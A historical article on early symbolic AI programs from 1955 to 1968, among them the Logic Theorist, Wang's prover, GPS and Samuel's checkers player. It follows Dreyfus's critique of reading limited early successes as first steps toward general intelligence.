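# Early symbolic AI demonstrations and the first-step fallacy

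## How early AI programs came to be read as first steps

In symbolic artificial intelligence (symbolic AI), programmers represent facts as symbols and write explicit rules for manipulating them. Its best-known early demonstrations date from 1955 to 1968, when a few researchers, mostly in the United States, wrote programs that played checkers, proved theorems in logic and geometry, solved algebra word problems and answered analogy questions from intelligence tests. A demonstration here means a program's success on a chosen set of problems, which its makers present as evidence of what its methods can do. Many people in the field saw these demonstrations as first steps toward general intelligence, the ability to handle roughly the range of problems that humans handle. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this was a mistake, and the error they alleged later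 became known as the "first-step fallacy".

BASEBALL, a program of the period, answered questions about baseball, provided that the user kept to a very small vocabulary and a few forms of sentence. *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology of AI papers, nonetheless presented it as an "important initial step" toward finding out what kind of information processing underlies understanding. Dreyfus (1965) criticized this remark in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. In its simplest form, the disputed inference is that the program already does a small part of what a person does in understanding a question, so the rest is a matter of adding more words, grammar and subjects. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the missing parts are like.

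### How a symbolic program solves a problem

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, gave the fullest account of what such a program consists of when they accepted the Turing Award, the main prize in computing. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) defines a symbol as a physical pattern inside the machine. Symbols that are physically related, such as by being side by side, make up an expression, and the machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. For instance, a logic program might hold the expression "P or Q" and a rule that turns it into "Q or P". The rule doesn't depend on what P and Q mean, so they could be claims about triangles or about the weather.

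Dreyfus (1972) explains in *What Computers Can't Do* that a digital computer operates on symbols that can stand for anything, so it can in principle reproduce any process that someone can spell out as instructions for handling separate elements. One machine could therefore serve for many tasks, and researchers who moved from checkers to geometry needed only a new program.

A program that has the right symbols still has to find a sequence of steps from its starting point to its goal. Newell and Simon (1976) describe this as generating possible solutions one after another until one passes a test. For example, a program might have to turn the number 2 into 13 in exactly three steps, each of which can add 3, double the number or subtract 1.

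- At the first level it can reach 5, 4 or 1.
- At the second level, 5 leads to 8, 10 and 4; 4 leads to 7, 8 and 3; and 1 leads to 4, 2 and 0.
- At the third level each of those nine numbers leads to three more, which makes 27 endpoints. Just one of them is 13, at the end of the branch that runs 2, 5, 10, 13.

This branching set of possible steps is called a search tree, and the number of choices at each point is its branching factor, here 3. A program that checks everything within three steps may have to look at 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 positions, which is easy for a computer. But if the branching factor is *b* and the solution lies *d* steps away, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> paths to consider. This number grows exponentially with *d*, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. With three choices at each step, there are 59,049 paths of ten steps.

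Programmers limited the search with heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the possibilities a program examines without guaranteeing success. In the number puzzle, an obvious heuristic is never to subtract, because 13 is larger than 2. This lowers the branching factor from 3 to 2, so the program has at most 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 positions to examine, and it still finds the answer. For a ten-step problem, the number of paths falls from 59,049 to 1,024. But if the target is 9 instead of 13, the only three-step route is 2, 5, 10, 9. That route ends in a subtraction, so a program with this heuristic will search its whole reduced tree without finding a solution.

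Real programs faced the same trade-off. When Newell was planning a chess program in 1955, he did not want the machine to spend time on moves that throw away the queen, but sacrificing the queen occasionally wins the game. According to Dreyfus, Newell's first idea was to have the machine look for queen sacrifices only rarely, at random. A good player looks for them in the positions where they matter, and heuristics were supposed to supply this selectivity.

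In their Turing lecture, Newell and Simon said that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". This claim helps explain the optimism of the period. If intelligence is skill in ordering a search, then it comes in degrees, and a program that prunes its search tree even modestly well has some of it.

### The five programs

Five programs carry most of the history. The results for the first three are those that Dreyfus reports.

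- **1955:** Arthur Samuel's checkers player, which chose moves by looking ahead, and which in a later version with learning beat a former Connecticut champion.
- **1956–57:** the Logic Theorist, by Newell, Cliff Shaw and Simon, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.
- **1959:** Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which proved school theorems such as the equality of the base angles of an isosceles triangle.
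- **1964:** Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which turned algebra word problems in English into equations and solved them.
- **1968:** ANALOGY, by Thomas Evans (the date is that of the best-known printing of his paper), which answered "A is to B as C is to which?" questions about geometric figures.

A person who does any of these things well seems to be thinking. But each task also has a definite goal and a limited set of objects, whether pieces on a board, lines of a proof or figures on a test sheet. Someone could therefore see the same program as a machine that had begun to think or as one that had mastered a small, tidy problem.

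### What made a success look like a step

The belief that did most to make early AI programs look like first steps was that simple and general intelligent behaviour differ only in degree of complexity. This can be called the continuum assumption. Dreyfus opened his 1965 paper with it, arguing that this belief and the early successes had together convinced people that a computer could simulate any cognitive performance. A program that proves 38 theorems shows, by itself, only that a computer can prove those 38 theorems. But if proving theorems, running a company and holding a conversation are assumed to lie on one scale, the program becomes evidence about the entire scale. On that assumption, its makers already have the right kind of process and need only add more facts, faster machines and better heuristics.

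Dreyfus was a hostile critic, and the people he described may not have accepted his description. The closest statement in Newell and Simon's own words came later, in the "physical symbol system hypothesis" of their Turing lecture. It holds that symbol manipulation is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. They explained that "sufficient" meant any symbol system of adequate size can, with further organisation, exhibit general intelligence. This is not quite the continuum assumption, because "further organisation" might include ideas that nobody had yet had. They also called the hypothesis an empirical one that could turn out false, and they observed that when a task is narrow, its designers can foresee all the variations, which hides how much intelligence a wider task would demand. Still, the hypothesis places the small programs and the human mind in a single class of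 systems that differ in size and organisation.

In the 1950s the same outlook appeared with fewer qualifications. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to running organisations, and his audience worked on factory schedules and similar calculations. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) presented the content of the talk as the two men's joint work.

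Simon began his argument, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), by distinguishing two kinds of problem. Well-structured problems are those that people can state explicitly in numbers and solve by known, practicable computations. All other problems are ill-structured, and Simon gave three reasons a problem might be. Its essential variables may be words rather than quantities, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy. Its goal may be vague, as when someone has to judge the quality of a school system. Or it may have no workable algorithm (a procedure sure to give the answer). He said that most of what managers decide lies toward the ill-structured end, where operations research had made little headway.

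Simon then announced that researchers had "the elements of a theory of heuristic (as contrasted with algorithmic) problem solving". He said the theory applied to both people and computers, and that any large, fast computer could have a program that exhibited intuition, insight and learning. His examples were a program by Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen that learned to distinguish the letter O from the letter A; the Logic Theorist, which he did not name; a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications; one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers"; several that played rudimentary chess; and the ILLIAC at the University of Illinois, which composed music. He warned that there were still very few successful heuristic programs.

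He then said, in a passage people have quoted ever since, that there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that their abilities would increase rapidly until, in "a visible future", the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

Simon was extrapolating, which means inferring future or wider performance from performance already observed. He projected forward in time, citing the speed of research. He also projected from letters, proofs and motors to everything that people think about. His ground for this second projection is harder to find in the speech, but it seems to lie in the category of ill-structured problems. Finding a proof belongs there because it deals in symbols and no practicable algorithm was available, although its goal is exact, since the last line either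 is the theorem or is not. Judging a school system belongs there because nobody can say exactly what would count as success. By putting both under one heading, with one theory of heuristics to cover them, Simon could present a program that found proofs as a start on the whole category. Someone who doubted that the two problems had much in common would have seen it as a start on only one kind of problem within that category.

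Simon set a deadline for only some of his predictions. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also said that within the same ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. His larger claim, that machines would cover the whole human range, had no deadline beyond the "visible future". In 1967, therefore, people could check the four dated predictions but not the belief that had inspired them.

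With its goal so far off, the field needed a way to tell whether it was making progress. In 1963, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of *Computers and Thought*, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", a phrase Dreyfus quotes from their book. This definition sets no minimum distance, so even a very small success counts if it is in the right direction. BASEBALL, with its handful of words, could therefore count as a step toward understanding language.

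But to apply the definition, one must already know which direction leads to the goal. The continuum assumption is that all intelligent behaviour lies on a single scale, so every new thing a program can do moves the field along it. Without that assumption, there is no fixed direction in which to measure progress. Dreyfus made this point when he retorted that the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress toward reaching the moon.

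The name for the error the critics saw here is still in use, though its meaning has shifted a little. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it), Bergstrom and West use it for the idea that surprisingly large recent progress makes still greater progress in the near future inevitable. The older sense, which fits the programs of 1955 to 1968, is about reaching a final goal rather than the pace of progress. In that sense, the first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating limited early success as proof, or as strong evidence, that carrying on will achieve the goal.

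## The Logic Theorist and the claim that "moderate extrapolation" would suffice

The Logic Theorist did more than any other program of the 1950s to make machine thought seem close, because people find proving theorems hard and admire those who can do it. Newell and Simon first described it in *The Logic Theory Machine*, a June 1956 report for the RAND Corporation. The report presents a system that relies on heuristics like those people use to solve problems, rather than the systematic algorithms usual in computing. O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, counts the Logic Theorist as the first published example of automated theorem proving. Martin Davis had written a program to prove theorems of additive arithmetic in 1954 but did not publish his results.

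### Working backward from the theorem

The program worked in the propositional calculus, the part of logic that deals with how "not", "or" and "implies" connect whole statements. *Principia Mathematica* builds this calculus on a few axioms, accepted without proof, and defines "A implies B" as "not-A or B". The letters are variables, and any expression can replace a variable as long as the same expression replaces it everywhere it occurs.

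A reader follows a finished proof from the axioms down to the theorem. The Logic Theorist searched in the opposite direction. It started from the theorem and looked for something on its list of axioms and earlier theorems from which the theorem would follow. It had three methods:

- Substitution looks for a listed expression that becomes the goal once suitable expressions replace its variables. If there is one, the proof is finished.
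- Detachment looks for a listed expression of the form "A implies B" in which B matches the goal. The program then has to prove only A, which becomes a new subproblem.
- Chaining applies when the goal itself has the form "A implies C". If the list contains "A implies B", it is enough to prove "B implies C". The method also works from the other end: if the list contains "B implies C", it is enough to prove "A implies B".

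The program tried substitution first. If that failed, it used detachment and chaining to create subproblems, and tried substitution on each as it appeared. It stored the ones it could not solve and later created further subproblems from them. The search ended when the program found a proof or ran out of subproblems, time or memory.

To save effort, the program also ran a similarity test before attempting a full match between the goal and a listed expression. For each side of the main "implies" in both, it counted the distinct variables, the places they filled and the levels of nested "or" and "implies". If the counts differed, it went on to the next expression. The test was fast, but it could reject a correct match. For example, one round of substitution turns the axiom "B implies (A or B)" into the goal "p implies ((q or r) or p)", but the test rejects the match because the right side of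 the axiom has two variables and the right side of the goal has three.

Theorem 2.01, one of the first in the book, shows the process in full. It reads "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that a statement that implies its own denial is false. One of the axioms is "(A or A) implies A". Both expressions have one variable filling two places on the left and one place on the right, so they pass the similarity test. The program then tries to make them identical.

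1. The main connective is "implies" in both, so the program compares the left sides: "p implies not-p" in the goal and "A or A" in the axiom.
2. The connectives on the left differ. By the definition of "implies", though, "p implies not-p" is the same as "not-p or not-p".
3. This matches "A or A" if not-p takes the place of A.
4. The right side of the axiom is A, which the same substitution turns into not-p. That is the right side of the goal.

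The proof takes three lines when written in the usual order. The first is the axiom, "(A or A) implies A". Substituting not-p for A gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p", and the definition of "implies" turns this into "(p implies not-p) implies not-p".

To prove theorem 2.45, "not-(p or q) implies not-p", the program needs a subproblem. It can get one from an earlier theorem, "(A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A)", whose right-hand part matches the goal if p replaces A and "p or q" replaces B. By detachment, the program then has to prove only "p implies (p or q)", which follows by substitution from another earlier theorem, "A implies (A or B)". The proof is short once the right theorem for detachment has been picked. But several listed theorems may have a right-hand part that matches, and each gives a different subproblem, most of them useless.

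### What the program proved

*Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), by Newell, Shaw and Simon, reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*, or 73 per cent. The theorems came in Whitehead and Russell's order, so the results that a proof needed had often appeared shortly before it, which must have helped.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) reported in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that about half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each additional step in the proof, and they thought the increase might be exponential. This matters a great deal for extrapolation. If, purely for illustration, each further step multiplied the time by five, a theorem five steps beyond a one-minute proof would take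 about two days, and one ten steps beyond it would take more than 18 years.

Most of the 14 failures occurred because the program ran out of time or space. Its makers knew of one theorem it could not prove at all and believed there was another. The program stopped after 23 minutes without proving theorem 2.31, which says that "p or (q or r)" implies "(p or q) or r". Such a failure does not show whether the expression is a theorem.

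History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* repeats a popular story that the Logic Theorist found a better proof of theorem 2.85. The story does not come from the 1957 paper. Even if it is true, finding a better proof of a known theorem is much less than discovering an important new theorem, which Simon had promised.

To show what heuristics contributed, Newell, Shaw and Simon compared their program with exhaustive search. They described a procedure that starts from the axioms and builds every possible proof, in order of length, until it reaches the desired theorem. They called it the British Museum algorithm, after the idea of monkeys at typewriters reproducing the museum's books. They estimated that such procedures would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45, which the Logic Theorist proved in 12 minutes. If exhaustive search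 is the only alternative to the program's method, heuristics account for nearly all of the time saved.

### Wang's program without heuristics

The logician Hao Wang took another approach in the summer of 1958, when he wrote three theorem-proving programs for an IBM 704 computer. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, Wang (1960) reported that the first program proved all 52 theorems the Logic Theorist had been given in less than five minutes, or under half a minute excluding the time for reading in the problems and printing the answers. It proved theorem 2.31, on which the Logic Theorist had failed, in about six seconds. Theorem 2.45 took it about three seconds, compared with the Logic Theorist's 12 minutes. The programs ran on different computers, which may explain part of this 240-fold difference but could hardly explain all of it.

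Wang's method depends on the propositional calculus being decidable, which means that mechanical procedures can always settle whether an expression is a theorem. The simplest is a truth table, which checks every combination of true and false. Theorem 2.01 has just two cases, and it holds in both. If p is true, "p implies not-p" is false, and a false statement implies anything. If p is false, not-p is true, and anything implies a true statement.

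Wang used a more elegant procedure that also prints a proof. It works on lines with an arrow in the middle, where the arrow means that if everything on the left is true, then at least one thing on the right is true. Each rule removes one connective. Theorem 2.45 goes as follows:

1. The starting line is "not-(P or Q) → not-P".
2. A negated expression may cross the arrow if it drops its "not". This gives "→ not-P, P or Q".
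3. The same rule moves P to the left: "P → P or Q".
4. An "or" on the right becomes a comma: "P → P, Q".
5. P now stands on both sides of the arrow, so the line is valid and the proof is complete.

The program never has to guess. Some rules split a line into two, but every new line is simpler than the one before, so the process must end. If a final line has no letter that appears on both sides of the arrow, the expression is not a theorem and the program has found a counterexample.

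Wang conceded that people would call the comparison unfair because the two approaches were so different, but he thought it revealed "a fundamental inadequacy" in Newell, Shaw and Simon's approach. They had set truth tables aside because these do not produce a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang replied that his own algorithm did produce proofs, and that it was "hardly just" to argue for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He also preferred the word "strategy" to "heuristic", which he said suggests the art of discovery but often means only a partial method that guarantees nothing.

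Davis (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, points out, however, that Wang's program was given only the statements of the theorems and proved them in its own way, without trying to follow Whitehead and Russell's style. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a theory of how people solve problems, and a fast procedure that no person would follow is irrelevant to that aim, just as a pocket calculator does not refute a theory of how children do sums. Wang also allowed that partial strategies might be worth studying where no efficient general algorithm exists, as in number theory.

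But the prediction about future machines depended not only on a theory of human thinking but also on heuristics being powerful enough to solve problems no algorithm could handle. The Logic Theorist could not show this, because its makers had tested it in a field where a good algorithm worked better. Dreyfus drew attention to this in 1965, when he called Wang's program the greatest achievement in mechanical theorem proving and noted that it used no heuristics.

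Wang's other two programs gave further reason to doubt how much could be inferred from the 52 theorems. They dealt with later chapters of *Principia*, on the predicate calculus with equality, which adds "all" and "some" to the logic of whole statements. No procedure can decide every question in the predicate calculus, but Wang found to his surprise that every theorem in this part of the book falls within a small region of it that a simple procedure can decide. His third program proved about 85 per cent of these theorems in an hour, and after further work he reported a total of nearly 400 proofs from *Principia*. Although the book had taken two great logicians years to write, its purely logical chapters therefore contained nothing that was hard for a well-designed program. Its reputation was a poor guide to how close a program that could prove its theorems was to proving difficult ones.

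Wang's second program is the most relevant to the prediction that a computer would discover a theorem as well as prove it. It formed propositions from the basic symbols, tested them and kept the theorems it judged nontrivial. In an hour it tested about 14,000 propositions and stored about 1,000 theorems. Wang called the result disappointing because his criteria for triviality were too crude and excluded too few theorems. The Logic Theorist and Wang's first program did not face this difficulty because a person supplied the statements to prove.

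Wang also extrapolated, writing that the new discipline seemed capable of yielding machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". He was more guarded when he lectured at Harvard in 1960. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* quotes him as saying that "results have been slight so far, but better than I expected". According to the newspaper, a computer had solved 376 *Principia* theorems in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours putting them into code.

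### "Only moderate extrapolation"

Newell, Shaw and Simon made their boldest statement about the reach of their programs in *The Processes of Creative Thinking*, a RAND paper. Dreyfus cites a version dated 16 September 1958, and a copy at Stanford is dated 28 January 1959. After recalling the feats predicted for mathematics and music, they wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from what existing programs could do would supply the extra ability these feats needed. They based this judgement on their "experience with the heuristics of logic and chess".

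This claim is stronger than a prediction that something will happen by a certain date. Someone could expect a machine to compose good music within ten years because they expect somebody to have a new idea by then. The 1958 passage instead treats progress as a matter of adding more of what existing programs already had. Newell and colleagues had claimed in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, published the same year, that "nothing more need be added" to make a successful problem solver.

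The Logic Theorist's record does not seem to support the word "moderate". The program had proved 38 elementary theorems that somebody else had chosen, and its running times rose steeply as the proofs grew longer. An important new theorem would presumably need a much longer proof, and someone or something would have to think of the theorem first. The authors may have reasonably hoped that better heuristics would hold down the running times, but they had not yet found those heuristics, and the passage is about the capacities of existing programs. They probably did not know of Wang's results, since he had obtained them only that summer.

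Chess was better evidence in one respect, because exhaustive search is infeasible there. Dr. Dobb's gives Claude Shannon's figure of 10<sup>120</sup> for the number of games a program would have to examine to play perfectly. If heuristics could produce good chess, they would have done something that no available algorithm could do. The value of this evidence therefore depended largely on how well the chess program played.

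### The chess program

Two other groups had programs playing chess before Newell, Shaw and Simon did. In 1956 a team at Los Alamos wrote one that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program followed in 1958 and ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, as the Logic Theorist had. Dr. Dobb's describes their chess program as the first attempt to imitate the way human masters play.

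They organised the program around goals, such as keeping the balance of material, controlling the centre of the board and developing the pieces. For each goal, one routine proposed moves that would serve it. The centre-control routine might propose advancing a central pawn. Other routines then checked whether the move harmed any other goal, for example by losing a piece. The program could therefore examine only a few moves, each with a purpose. It was an attempt to do what Newell had wanted in 1955, when he was worrying about queen sacrifices.

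The paper that set out this design also said that the program was "not yet fully debugged", so little could be said about its behaviour, although it was "good in the opening". In the opening, a player mostly controls the centre and develops pieces, so success there is little evidence of how the program would play the rest of the game. Dreyfus could find no other chess results behind the appeal to "experience with the heuristics of logic and chess". He complained that other writers soon exaggerated these results. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines would answer a master's moves with the correct textbook replies until some point in the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game".

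According to Dreyfus, the program played five or six recorded games, all of them poor. In the last official one, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. This became the best-known fact about the program, but Dreyfus seems to be the only source for it. He cites no source himself, and he was not neutral. His general verdict is better supported, because he could quote a 1963 RAND memorandum by Newell that rated the play of all three early programs as roughly equal and "mediocre". Heuristics had given the later programs no clear advantage over the Los Alamos program, which used no heuristics, except that the later programs played on a full-sized board.

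All of this happened after September 1958, so the three men could not have known that their program would lose to a child. But they cited it as grounds for confidence knowing that it still had bugs and that nobody could yet say how well it played.

Simon wrote about chess again in 1962, this time with Peter Simon and about a narrower task. Their program searched for checkmating combinations, some "as difficult as any that have been recorded in chess history". It considered only lines in which the attacker gives check on every move. A player in check has few legal replies, so the search tree stays small. Dreyfus objected that the article mentioned this restriction without emphasis and wrongly implied that similar heuristics would explain how masters play in the middle game. Most middle-game moves are not checks, so the defender has many more replies.

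### The General Problem Solver

The obvious next step was a program not tied to any one subject. By 1959 Newell, Shaw and Simon had built the General Problem Solver (GPS), which worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, identified a difference between them and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If it could not yet carry out the operation, it set the subgoal of making the operation possible. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can reduce. The car will not start because it needs a new battery, so getting one becomes the subgoal, and so on.

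GPS solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle and other problems of about the same difficulty. In the puzzle, both groups have to cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The method was general in that it was not specific to boats or logic, but for each new kind of problem a person had to supply the objects, the operations and a table showing which operations reduce which differences. For the nursery school example, someone would have had to tell the program beforehand that distance was the relevant difference and that cars and batteries could help reduce it.

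Newell and Simon also compared the steps GPS took with the transcript of a person thinking aloud over the same problem, and found that the two agreed to some extent. In April 1961 they concluded that GPS gave "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. Dreyfus described this caution as soon giving way to enthusiasm, citing a paper in which Simon said that the mystery around "intuition" and "judgment" was starting to dissolve. But Dreyfus's own bibliography dates Simon's paper to February 1961, two months before the cautious one.

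Dreyfus was right, however, that the work had run into trouble. In December 1962 Newell reported on the problems he and his colleagues had met in organising the chess program, the Logic Theorist and above all GPS. He admitted that most were "unsolved to some extent", either because the team had no solution or because its solution was unsatisfactory. When Dreyfus surveyed the field three years later, he found no report of further progress on them.

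## Samuel's checkers player and Gelernter's geometry prover

Two IBM programs published in 1959 offered alternatives to Newell, Shaw and Simon's heuristics for guiding a search. Arthur Samuel's checkers player adjusted how it judged positions as it played, and Herbert Gelernter's geometry prover checked possible steps against a diagram. Both did well, and people soon drew conclusions from them about much harder tasks.

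### How the checkers player chose a move

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) explains that he worked on machine learning in his spare time and preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him focus more on learning. Checkers has definite rules and a definite goal, but nobody knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or draw. Exhaustive search was hopeless because, by his estimate, a machine examining three billion moves a second would need about 10<sup>21</sup> centuries to explore the whole game. He also acknowledged the game's value as a demonstration, since playing against people offers convincing evidence "for those who do not believe that machines can learn".

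The program generated its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on, then scored the position at the end of each branch. It could not simply choose the branch with the highest score, because the opponent would have to cooperate. Suppose the program has two moves. The opponent's replies to the first lead to scores of +9 and −4, and the replies to the second lead to +3 and +2. A sensible opponent will choose the reply that leads to −4 after the first move and the one that leads to +2 after the second, so the second move is better. This procedure, which programmers call minimaxing, takes the smallest score wherever the opponent moves and the largest wherever the program moves. The score this produces for the current position is called its backed-up score.

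In the opening, the program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It looked further if a capture was pending, because counting pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading, but never more than 20 moves ahead. It usually took about 30 seconds to choose a move.

The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, each a number comparing the two sides, such as how many more squares one side could move to than the other. The most important feature was the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Samuel fixed the sign of this feature himself. If he had reversed it, the program would have learned to play give-away checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

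Samuel's checkers program was better evidence for heuristics than Dreyfus allowed in 1965, when he wrote that it did not use heuristic search techniques. The 1959 version did follow every legal move to its minimum depth, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program examined only a few. But Samuel's rule for when to stop looking is a heuristic, and so are the features the program used as a proxy for winning.

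### Learning by remembering

Samuel tried two methods of learning. The simpler was rote learning, in which the program saved positions from its games along with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. If the program always looked three moves ahead and its search reached a saved position, the stored score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It then saved the position it had searched from with this better score, and a later game could extend the search to nine moves.

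In the first attempts, the program could put off a win forever. Two kings can beat one from almost any arrangement, so once the program had stored enough of these arrangements, every move it considered led to a certain win, and the scores did not favour the most direct one. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing the size of a score for each move it was passed back up the tree. A quick win then scored higher than a slow one, and when the program was losing, it chose the line that took longest.

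By 1959 the program had stored about 53,000 positions. It played a very good opening and recognised most winning and losing endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and "definitely not" an expert. The middle game probably lagged because its positions may never recur, while the same positions come up again in openings, which resemble one another, and in endings, which have few pieces.

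Samuel estimated that the program would need at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million, to play the middle game significantly better, and that collecting them would take "an inordinate amount of play". The method had quickly produced real success, but his calculation showed that continuing with it on the same machine would not produce a master. He concluded that checkers was "not completely amenable" to the method.

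### Learning by correcting the weights

The second method, which Samuel called learning by generalization, changed the weights in the score instead of storing positions. The program had only its own score to correct against, so Samuel used a score found by looking ahead as the standard. He observed that this score is more reliable than one read directly off the board, even with the same weights, because it reflects more of the position's consequences. If the weights were perfect, the two scores would agree, and judging a position directly would be as good as searching to the end of the game.

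The program therefore saved the direct score of each position it reached. At its next move, it subtracted the saved score from the new backed-up score, and Samuel called the difference delta. The following example of an adjustment uses invented numbers, only two adjustable features, and a position in which neither side is ahead in pieces.

1. The program can move to seven more squares than its opponent, so its mobility is +7. It has slightly less control of the centre, so that feature is −1. The weights are 2 for mobility and 8 for the centre, which gives a score of 14 − 8 = 6.
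2. At the next move, looking ahead gives a backed-up score of 18. Delta is 18 − 6 = +12, so the earlier position was better than it had seemed.
3. Mobility had pushed the score up, so it deserved more influence. The centre had pulled the score down, so it deserved less.
4. For each feature, the program keeps a running correlation between −1 and +1, which records how regularly the sign of the feature's contribution has matched the sign of delta. Suppose it stood at 0.20 for mobility and 0.52 for the centre. Mobility matched this time, so its correlation moves a sixteenth of the way toward +1 and becomes 0.25. The centre did not, so its correlation moves a sixteenth of the way toward −1 and becomes about 0.43.
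5. The feature with the largest correlation gets the maximum weight, here 8, and the program sets the other weights in proportion, using only powers of two. Before the move, the centre's correlation was 2.6 times that of mobility, which by Samuel's rule made its weight four times as large. It is now 1.7 times, which makes the weight only twice as large. The weight for mobility rises from 2 to 4.
6. With the new weights, the earlier position would have scored 28 − 8 = 20, which is much nearer to 18.

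The more often the program had used a feature, the smaller each adjustment became, down to one part in 256. Later researchers consider this method an early example of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards and penalties.

But agreement between the two scores is not enough by itself. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a program could achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, since the number never changes. He prevented this by fixing the piece advantage in the score so that the program could not alter it. The program could learn how much mobility or the centre was worth only because a person had already specified what they were supposed to achieve.

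Samuel's program practised against itself, as two players called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha had settled on a combination that no small change could improve. Samuel supplied 38 features besides piece advantage, and the program used 16 of them at a time. It kept moving the least useful one to the back of a reserve list and trying another.

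### How well it learned

The first test was a series of 28 games that began with all weights equal. Play was "extremely poor" in the first seven games and still rather bad after 14. Some fairly good amateurs who played the machine during the next seven agreed that it was tricky but beatable, and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. But the learning was erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program was rewarding what it had previously penalised.

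Samuel made several changes. One made the program react less strongly when delta was positive, because it had been learning the wrong lessons from its opponents' mistakes. The weights became much steadier in a second series, in which Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first. Samuel warned that the two sets of game results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during some of the games.

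The two methods had almost opposite strengths. The program that corrected its weights soon played a good middle game, but its openings were weak. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending taught in beginners' books.

Samuel concluded that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of playing time. This became the paper's most striking claim, since it seems to answer the old objection that a machine can do only what its programmer knows how to do. The standard was modest, because Samuel later described himself as "not a very good checker player". Still, the claim was true, and the result was different in kind from the Logic Theorist's 38 proofs, because that program improved only by adding theorems to its list.

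Samuel wrote that the principles behind his program were "of course, applicable to many other situations", and that learning schemes that greatly outperformed an average person might eventually become economical for real problems. He gave no date for this, and he named the main obstacles: many economically important problems lack definite rules, his tests had reached the point of diminishing returns, and he had no satisfactory way of making the program invent its own features.

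### The game against Robert Nealey

In the summer of 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, and this game did more for its reputation than anything in the 1959 paper. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* describes Nealey as a self-described "checkers master". Dreyfus called him a former Connecticut champion, and Samuel called him the blind checkers champion of the United States. Checkers players divided themselves into minor, major and master players, and apparently everyone but Nealey considered him a major player. He would have beaten most people easily, but he was well below the leading masters.

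The win also depended heavily on one move. According to the blog brainwagon, Nealey lost when he played from square 32 to square 27. The blog reports that Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built a much stronger program called Chinook, considered the game virtually a draw until then. After the move, Chinook could prove a win for Samuel's program by searching 11 moves ahead and consulting its table of solved endings. The mistake was not obvious, since the blogger's own program chose the same move after searching 18 moves deep. Samuel's program still had to exploit the mistake, and it did. One game decided this way shows that the program could beat a player of Nealey's strength, but not that it usually would.

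People read far more into the win. *Solving the Game of Checkers*, a paper that Cambridge University Press put online in 2025, recalls that it caused a sensation and went down in the historical record as having solved the game. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says this false impression led researchers to move on to chess and largely ignore checkers for more than 25 years. They took a single success as proof that the work was already finished, rather than expecting too much of the future, and so stopped doing the work that would have tested that belief.

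Samuel (1967), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reported a later return match with Nealey in which the program drew five games and lost one. Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four games he played against it by mail in 1965, though it drew one hurried game with him over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat more recent versions twice. These draws are respectable, but the program had not beaten a master, and Samuel said so in the first lines of his paper.

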